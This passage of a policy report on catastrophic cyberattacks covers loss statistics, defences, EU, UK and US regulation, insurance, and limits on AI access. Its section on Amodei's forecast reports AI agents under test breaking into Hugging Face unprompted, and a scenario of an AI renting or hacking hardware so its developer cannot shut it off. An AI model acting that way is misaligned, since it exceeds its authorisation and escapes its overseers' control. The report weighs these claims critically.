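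The data also do not show that the power law holds for the largest events. Two other curves, on which extreme losses are much rarer, fitted slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. They think it may be too pessimistic, since people react to an attack. During NotPetya, for example, companies it had not yet reached began switching off their computers.

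A simpler calculation uses only the fact that no trillion-dollar event happened in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024. If such events occur at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is:

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-27\lambda}$$

If trillion-dollar events happened once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in the record would be 76%, so their absence would be unsurprising. That chance falls below 5% only if they happen more often than once every nine years. The record is strong evidence against frequent trillion-dollar events, but it does not rule out rare ones. It also does not show that rare ones are likely, because a rate of zero fits it best. The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful if AI is changing what attackers can do.

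ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that many experts would not be surprised by another attack on the scale of WannaCry or NotPetya. They would be shocked if malware reached a quarter of the world's computer systems, far more than WannaCry did, but they consider it possible.

### Is cyber damage easier to undo?

Johansmeyer expects a limit mainly because damage from a cyberattack is easier to reverse than damage from a storm. He compares the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut off power for a few hours, with Hurricane Ida in 2021. The storm destroyed over 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers, and left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without electricity for more than a week. Crews had to replace all of this equipment, and Johansmeyer points out in a later article that damaged equipment can be hard even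 to reach after a hurricane.

The totals fit this argument. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much as the cyber events on his first list. In 2024 alone they cost $320 billion, almost as much as all 24 events on his newest list combined.

The CrowdStrike accident also supports his view. Staff had to repair far more computers than Ida destroyed poles, but nobody had to manufacture replacements or clear roads to reach the machines, so nearly all were working again within a week.

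However, restoring a computer does not restore what people lost while it was down. The total cost of an event is roughly:

$$L = R + \int_0^T v(t)\,dt$$

*R* is the cost of repairs, *T* is how long the service is out, and *v(t)* is the harm per day at time *t*. Reversibility keeps *R* low and usually keeps *T* short, but it doesn't reduce *v*. The daily harm can rise steeply once reserves such as a hospital's stored water run out, and it can include permanent harm such as deaths.

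Johansmeyer accepts part of this, writing that the economic effects are largely a function of time. The disagreement is therefore about whether an attack could keep essential services down for weeks over a wide area. Past attacks on electricity have not come close, though stoppages at single companies, such as Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover, have lasted for weeks. Reversibility is a good reason to expect most events to stay small. It is a weaker limit on the worst one, because a very large attack could also stop the services needed for repairs.

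### Amodei's forecast

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet (Amodei, 2026). He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far more than any attack on record. A loss of $200 billion would be about 15 times the loss from NotPetya in today's money.

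Amodei's warning followed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but he argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he called for slower AI development on those grounds. He knows such models well because his company sells them, but this also gives him an interest in how powerful they seem.

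In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), several security specialists said the forecast was implausible. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. The phrase could describe an infection of half the world's home routers or a shutdown of the world's banks, which would cause very different amounts of harm.

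A swarm of AI agents also costs more to run than an ordinary botnet. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, explained that hijacked devices cost their operator almost nothing, whereas agents need models and computing power. In the campaign that NorForge observed in October, each successful break-in cost about $50. At that price, taking over a billion devices one by one would cost $50 billion. Cost is less of a limit for ordinary malware that AI has only helped to write, because copies of it run on the victims' machines.

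Lee added that companies offering commercial models can watch for such activity and cut it off. Attackers can avoid this by using open-weight models, but they still have to pay for the computing. But Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told ABC News (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026) that an AI system might rent or hack other hardware, and its developer could then no longer switch it off.

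Amodei did not explain how agents would get from one break-in to control of the internet, which is the biggest gap in the forecast. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea far-fetched and compared it to inventing science fiction plots without showing the steps. The Hugging Face incident does not show those steps either. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that the test environment's security was extremely lax. The incident is therefore better evidence of what agents may try than of how far they would get against a well-defended network.

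Attackers could cause serious harm by compromising much less than the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti said that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". The CrowdStrike accident supports both claims. The critics have a strong case against a literal takeover, but it does little to rule out a very costly event.

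### How to judge the forecast

The 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. Amodei said what a swarm *could* do by then, and he was assuming agents that pursue goals nobody gave them and developers who lack the necessary safeguards. If nothing happens by the end of September 2027, this will count against him only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the forecast a 20% chance of being right, and thinks that a capable swarm would have a 10% chance of actually causing a catastrophe in that time. A quiet year would then lower the 20% to:

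$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

A large attack would not necessarily prove him right either. If criminals directed it, or if it began with an ordinary software supplier and involved no AI, it would show that the internet is fragile but not that a swarm can take it over.

Tests of what AI agents can do would be more informative. The forecast would gain support if, by September 2027, independent evaluators found that groups of agents could spread through many separately run, actively defended networks, stay there after a clean-up, and obtain computing power that their developers could not cut off. Evidence only that agents could spread this way would support a narrower warning about large attacks. The AI Security Institute's results from December 2026 are a step toward such evidence, but they concern single simulated networks with no security team.

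The forecast would look wrong if the strongest models still failed such tests in September 2027, or if providers and network operators reliably stopped real swarms while they were small. Amodei's supporters could reply that his warning had led companies to slow down or add safeguards. To assess that reply, evaluators would need to test companies' strongest models, including any unreleased ones, with the safeguards switched off.

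## What stops or limits a cascade

The damage from a cyberattack depends largely on how many systems it reaches and how long they stay down. Defenders can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, limit how far malware or a faulty update spreads, detect problems sooner and recover faster. Most of these measures also help with accidents.

### Fewer flaws

In older programming languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory outside its permitted area. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these mistakes. Microsoft said in 2019 that memory errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities it patched each year.

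The best evidence that memory-safe languages reduce memory flaws comes from Google's Android. Its engineers switched to these languages for new code and left most of the old code alone. Android's yearly count of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and the share of its vulnerabilities that were memory flaws fell from 76% to 24%. Most such flaws are in recently written code, since people gradually find and fix the older ones, so Google got much of the benefit without an expensive rewrite. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, which also improved its testing in those years.

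Switching to a memory-safe language still costs money, because programmers have to learn the language and connect new code to old. It also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. Log4j is written in Java, and the Cloudflare program that crashed in November 2025 was written in Rust, both of which are memory-safe. Rust made the program stop instead of misusing memory, but the websites behind it still went down.

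### Smaller reach

A company can divide its network into sections and allow only the traffic that each section needs. Suppose that *N* machines are in *s* equal sections, and that malware in one section has a chance *x* of getting into each of the others. The expected number of infected machines is:

$$E = \frac{N}{s}\,\bigl(1 + (s-1)x\bigr)$$

Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs. If a network of that size were divided into ten equal sections, and malware in the first section had a 10% chance of spreading to each of the others, the expected number of infected machines would be 8,550. The number of sections and the 10% chance are invented for illustration. If the sections share administrators' passwords, the chance of spreading may be close to 100%, and dividing the network achieves little.

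Most public evidence for network separation comes from companies that lacked it, because an infection that stays in one office rarely makes the news. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown showed that separation keeps a service running only if the operator trusts it and can manage without the business systems on the other side. Separation also slows everyday work, since staff and suppliers need permission to cross each boundary.

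*Staged updates* limit the reach of a supplier's mistakes. The supplier sends a new version to a small group of machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. After the accident, the company promised to release such files in stages, and in December 2025 Cloudflare made a similar promise about configuration changes.

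Releasing updates in stages catches only faults that show up quickly. It would not have revealed the spying code in SolarWinds' update, and the defect behind Microsoft's email outage in November 2026 stayed hidden for three months. A staged release also delays a security patch for everyone outside the first group, while attackers may already be studying it.

### Earlier detection

Security teams look for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant's computer suddenly contacting hundreds of others, but harmless oddities greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose a company has a million logins a day, ten of them by an intruder, and uses a tool that flags 90% of the intruder's logins and 0.1% of the rest. The tool will raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day. Someone has to check them all, which is a large part of the cost of monitoring.

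Detecting an attack limits damage only if it leads to a response. The Co-op and Transport for London both contained intrusions by restricting their own systems, but lost sales or services as a result. A worm as fast as Slammer requires an automatic response, which can itself cause an outage if the alarm is false.

One organisation's discovery can also protect others. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a new form that CISA introduced on 9 November. In the form, the agency asks victims to describe attacks in standard terms so that it can recognise when apparently separate incidents belong to the same campaign.

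### Quicker recovery

A backup helps only if the attacker cannot reach it. Maersk's copies of its login data were all on the same network, and one survived only because of a power cut. An *offline* backup is disconnected from the network except while someone updates it.

In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells protection against ransomware, 94% of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. The median cost of recovery was $3 million where backups were compromised and $375,000 where they were not. Some of that difference is probably because organisations whose backups survived had better security overall.

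Offline backups are less convenient than connected ones. A company that makes one each week will lose half a week of data on average when it has to restore. The newest backup may also contain the intruder's malware, so the company needs to keep older backups and practice restoring them.

Staff who have practised manual operation can keep a service running while its computers are down. In March 2019 ransomware hit 22,000 computers at the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which refused to pay and restored its systems from backups. The BBC reported that workers switched production lines to manual control and that retired employees came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars, because manual work was slower and some plants stopped.

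Staff lose the ability to run systems by hand unless they practise, and practice takes them away from normal production. Manual operation also does not suit every service. Workers can turn a valve by hand, but they could not process a day of US interbank payments on paper.

### Would more variety help?

In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, which argued that Microsoft's dominance was a danger to society. Nearly all desktop computers ran Windows, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them, much as one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. The paper called this a *monoculture*. It also argued that Microsoft had tied its products tightly together to keep customers from leaving, which made the software more complicated and therefore more likely to have flaws.

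Geer and his co-authors did not expect the market to solve the problem, because leaving Windows was expensive for each customer. They wanted governments to force Microsoft to make its products work with competitors' systems, and suggested that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry or government agency. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper. Soon afterwards, Geer lost his job at @stake, a security company that worked for Microsoft.

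A small calculation shows what variety can and cannot do. Suppose that a country divides its computers equally among *k* products, and that each product independently has a chance *q* of a disastrous failure in a given year. Then:

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1-(1-q)^k, \qquad P(\text{all fail}) = q^k$$

If *q* is 5%, a country with one product has a 5% chance of losing all its computers. With four products, it has an 18.5% chance of losing at least a quarter of them, but only about one chance in 160,000 of losing them all. The average loss is 5% of computers in both cases. Variety makes failures more frequent but smaller, which is an improvement if the harm rises steeply once substitutes run out.

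The main objection to using a variety of products is that staff have more flaws to patch and more systems to learn. Inside a single company, variety may also help an intruder who needs only one way in. In the example above, a company that runs all four products on one connected network has an 18.5% chance each year that someone breaks in through at least one of them. The company benefits from variety only if the sections of its network are well separated or one product can take over from another.

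Birman and Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), argue that standard products make configuration mistakes easier to avoid. They prefer to keep a single product and have software automatically vary the internal arrangement of each copy, so that an attack that works on one copy is less likely to work on another. Modern operating systems do this to some extent. The variation makes memory errors harder to exploit, but it doesn't stop attacks that use stolen passwords or a malicious update from the supplier.

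Different products may also share flaws. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same test case over 1,200 times, far more often than if their mistakes had been independent. But Garcia and colleagues (2011) examined about 15 years of vulnerability records for 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few flaws in common.

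A buyer may not know which components its products share. Forscey and colleagues give the example of VxWorks, an operating system inside more than 200 million devices across all critical infrastructure sectors. In 2019, researchers revealed serious flaws in it. Two competing suppliers may have used VxWorks without telling their customers.

Geer and colleagues were right about the danger of shared flaws, as WannaCry and CrowdStrike's update later showed. In 2000, several US agencies avoided the worst of ILOVEYOU because they used a different email program. But a fixed limit on market share is crude and could push some organisations onto worse software. A second provider makes most sense for services whose loss would stop everything else, such as identity checks or payments, and it helps only if the customer has practised switching.

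### Why firms spend too little

A company that chooses unusual software makes the whole country a little safer, but it alone pays for the extra work. Most security spending has the same problem. Suppose that a measure costs *c* a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious attack by Δ*p*. If an attack would cost the company *L* and everyone else *E*, the measure is worthwhile for the company when the first condition holds, and for society when the second does:

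$$\Delta p \, L > c, \qquad \Delta p \,(L+E) > c$$

Suppose a company can spend £3 million a year to cut its yearly chance of an attack from 4% to 2%. If an attack would cost the company £100 million, the measure saves it £2 million a year on average, so the company loses money by buying it. If suppliers and customers would lose another £100 million, the measure saves everyone combined £4 million a year, which is more than it costs. These figures are invented, but the equal split of losses between the company and its suppliers and customers is close to the estimate for Jaguar Land Rover. For NotPetya, the central estimate of customers' losses was four times the direct victims' losses.

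Companies take some account of other people's losses because they fear losing customers, and Maersk compensated many of its customers. But buyers often cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so it is hard for a careful supplier to charge more. Pain notes that contracts often cap a security vendor's liability at what the customer paid for the service, and that it is hard to prove negligence in court after a data breach.

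Managers' incentives may also differ from the company's. WIRED reported that Maersk had approved and budgeted for a security redesign before NotPetya, partly to divide up its network better. Senior IT managers' bonuses did not depend on the redesign, and they never carried it out.

Pain favours making technology firms liable for insecure products. The EU's revised product liability rules go a little way in this direction by covering software from 9 December 2026. However, they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or lost personal data, not businesses for lost sales. Liability could also discourage volunteers, so the rules exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

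### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | In force, with gaps in national law | Manage cyber risks, report incidents, hold management accountable |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Report exploited flaws, later build and support secure products |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Applies since January 2025 | Test financial firms' systems, report incidents, control technology suppliers |
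| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Not yet law | Report incidents, warn affected customers |
| CIRCIA (US) | Passed in 2022, final rule pending | Report incidents and ransom payments |

NIS2 covers 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport, according to O’Keeffe (2026), in *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice for failing to*. It also directs organisations to consider their suppliers’ security, which matters for cascades. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

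NIS2 is a directive, so it works through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission announced that it was taking Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's highest court for failing to implement it (The News International, *EU takes Ireland, Spain, France and Netherlands to court over cybersecurity rules*, 2026). In August Ireland still faced a penalty of €2.8 million plus daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines for failing to adopt EU*, 2026).

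Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to computer programs, to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities via the Single Reporting* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says a final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to the authorities, and a leaked list of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous. The authorities may delay passing the reports on in exceptional circumstances.

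*CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) confirms that the reporting duty applies to incidents affecting products already on the market. The duty should therefore cover refrigeration controllers like those attackers reached in October and November, even though their makers are not yet required to repair them.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act deals most directly with shared providers. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave an important supplier. It also has European supervisors oversee providers they consider critical to the financial sector. The supervisors published their first list of these providers on 18 November 2025, naming 19 companies, including the European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Cloudflare, which had its worst outage in six years that day, was not on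 the list.

UK regulations from 2018 impose security duties on operators of essential services such as water and energy. Since April 2024, UK law has also banned manufacturers from selling consumer devices with easily guessed default passwords, the weakness that Mirai relied on.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computers. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that these companies, along with digital service providers, would have to notify any customers an incident had probably harmed. Regulated organisations would send the authorities a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, even for some intrusions that had not yet disrupted anything. The House of Lords is due to consider the latest amendments on 7 December.

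Late amendments to the bill would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*). Another amendment concerns learning from security incidents that involve AI (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). A Lords committee called the bill a useful baseline but too limited in scope (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The bill excludes most of the public sector, although a government cyber official told the committee that the sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

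The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, but the rule that would put the law into effect is not yet final. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the rule was expected by September. It went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there in November.

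Once it takes effect, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, according to Mascellino. Separate rules for government contractors that handle sensitive data were also unfinished in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026). Those rules would require reports within 72 hours and compliance with NIST's security standards.

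### Whether the rules work

A duty to report may help other organisations protect themselves, and the prospect of disclosure may encourage companies to spend more on security, but reporting does not itself fix a flaw. The best evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from older US laws that required companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws and found that identity theft from data breaches fell by about 6%. This effect is modest and concerns a different kind of harm, so it is weak evidence about whether the new rules will prevent outages.

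There is also some evidence that basic security standards help. The British government says that organisations with the controls in its voluntary Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims, though much of this difference may be because careful organisations are more likely to join. Organisations also could not have learned from a simple certificate whether a supplier such as SolarWinds had sent them malicious code.

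The EU's main rules are too recent for a good test of their effect on large events. Because such events are rare, a few years without one would be little evidence that the rules work. Better early signs would be faster patching at regulated firms, shorter outages, and successful drills in which firms switch to another provider.

Reporting can also take time away from recovery, because the same people may be writing notices and restoring systems. Warnings to customers can look like fraud. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, although the company behind the survey, Exclaimer, sells email services.

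### Why one event is hard to insure

Insurance could give firms a reason to improve their security, since an insurer can charge careless customers more. It works well when customers have their losses at different times. Suppose that an insurer has *n* customers, each with a chance *p* of losing *L* in a year, and that the correlation between any two customers' losses is ρ. The standard deviation of total claims is:

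$$\sigma = L\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year, expects £100 million in claims whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about £10 million, so a modest reserve is enough. A correlation of 0.01 between customers' losses raises the standard deviation to about £100 million. If one event hits every customer, the insurer owes £10 billion in a single year, 100 times the expected amount.

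A home insurer can limit this problem by selling policies in many regions, because one storm cannot hit them all. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* points out that linked cyber losses have no such simple geographical boundary. A bakery in Spain and a law firm in Canada may fail together if they use the same software.

Insurers can share large losses with reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) or with investors. A *catastrophe bond* pays investors a high return but lets the insurer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. Pain describes how the insurer Beazley raised $81.5 million through a series of cyber bonds in 2023. Financial markets have far more money than insurers, but investors dislike risks that are hard to model and claims that may take years to settle. Cyber deals made up less than 1% of this market at the time.

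### Who paid for NotPetya

Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* attributed about 85% of the insured losses from NotPetya to property insurance that did not specifically mention cyber risk. Two large claims made up more than 80% of the total. WannaCry cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million, so how much insurers pay depends heavily on which companies an attack hits and what their policies cover.

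Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that covered lost data and interrupted business. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They argued that Russia had launched NotPetya as part of its conflict with Ukraine. Merck replied that the exclusion applied to armed conflict, not to malware that reached a drug company through accounting software.

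A New Jersey court sided with Merck in December 2021, partly because insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years without changing their policies' wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, when about $700 million was still in dispute. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022. The New Jersey rulings interpret an old clause in one state, so they do not establish that every policy covers an attack by a government.

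Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. The exclusions protect insurers from some of the largest losses but leave customers uninsured against attacks for which they may most need cover.

The exclusion for state attacks also makes payment depend on who was responsible, which may take years to determine. Nobody has publicly established who attacked Jaguar Land Rover or the supermarket refrigerators. A small criminal group could cause equally widespread losses without triggering the exclusion, so insurers also cap payments and often exclude failures of power or telecommunications networks.

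### Public backstops

Some insurers want governments to pay the part of a loss above an agreed threshold. Private companies could then offer more cover because they would know the most they could lose. Pain adds that taxpayers would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway, so it is better to agree the terms beforehand. Britain arranged its guarantee of a £1.5 billion loan for Jaguar Land Rover only after an attack.

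Insurance against terrorism and floods offers precedents. Britain's Pool Re, which insurers own and the Treasury backs, already covers terrorist cyberattacks that cause physical damage, but not those that cause only financial loss. In 2023 it was reportedly considering wider cover for attacks by states.

In 2022 the US Treasury asked for opinions on a federal cyber insurance scheme. Pain counted 55 responses, which showed some support but also many doubts, including among insurers. None of the major global reinsurers replied individually. Critics worried that firms and insurers would become careless if the government bore the worst losses. A hostile state might also find a large attack more attractive if the victim's government would have to pay.

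Pain would make firms and insurers bear the first losses, charge premiums for the guarantee and recover public money afterwards. These conditions would reduce carelessness, although a premium is hard to set when models give such different estimates. Pain wrote for the Geneva Association, whose members run insurance companies and would benefit from public support. The guarantee would not directly stop a cascade, but it could keep firms solvent while they recovered. Staying solvent helped firms contain the losses after NotPetya. The guarantee would reduce risk further only if cover depended on measures such as tested backups.

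### Limits on access to AI models

AI developers try to keep attackers from using their models. They train models to refuse harmful requests, watch accounts for signs of an attack, check users' identities, and give their strongest models only to selected organisations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether people can misuse AI for cyberattacks depends on which safeguards developers adopt and how they test them. He proposes laws that would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing.

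Refusals are easy to apply to every user, and they slowed some participants in RAND's trial. But the same request may come from an attacker or from someone defending a hospital, and the model often cannot distinguish the two. A strict model therefore hinders legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it asked for help during an attack.

Monitoring accounts gives a company more information than checking each request separately, because a series of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. The company can then close accounts and warn victims, and much of the public evidence about misuse comes from this monitoring. However, monitoring requires the company to examine what customers do, and it often catches attackers too late to prevent a break-in.

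Identity checks let AI developers refuse fewer requests from people with a good reason to make them, and make it easier to hold someone responsible for abuse. OpenAI introduced a scheme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. These checks disadvantage users who value privacy or lack the right documents, and independent researchers without a well-known employer. Developers also cannot tell from a person's identity what that person intends to do.

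All these measures work best on models that run on the developer's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model for download, it can't monitor how people use it or recall the copies, and whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to keep. A company that restricts its own model can't stop an attacker from downloading a comparable one, but it can still deny attackers the best model. Running a large model privately also requires hardware and skill, and firms that rent out computers can monitor for abuse.

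Limited release therefore mainly gives defenders more time, perhaps 6 to 10 months if downloadable models still lag as far behind as they did in 2025. If a patch came out on the first day, Verizon's figures suggest that roughly a tenth of machines would still be vulnerable at the end of that period. But the delay helps only if somebody writes the patch before the delay ends, and maintainers have yet to patch most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Developers who restrict a model could make the delay more useful by paying people to fix flaws as well as find them.
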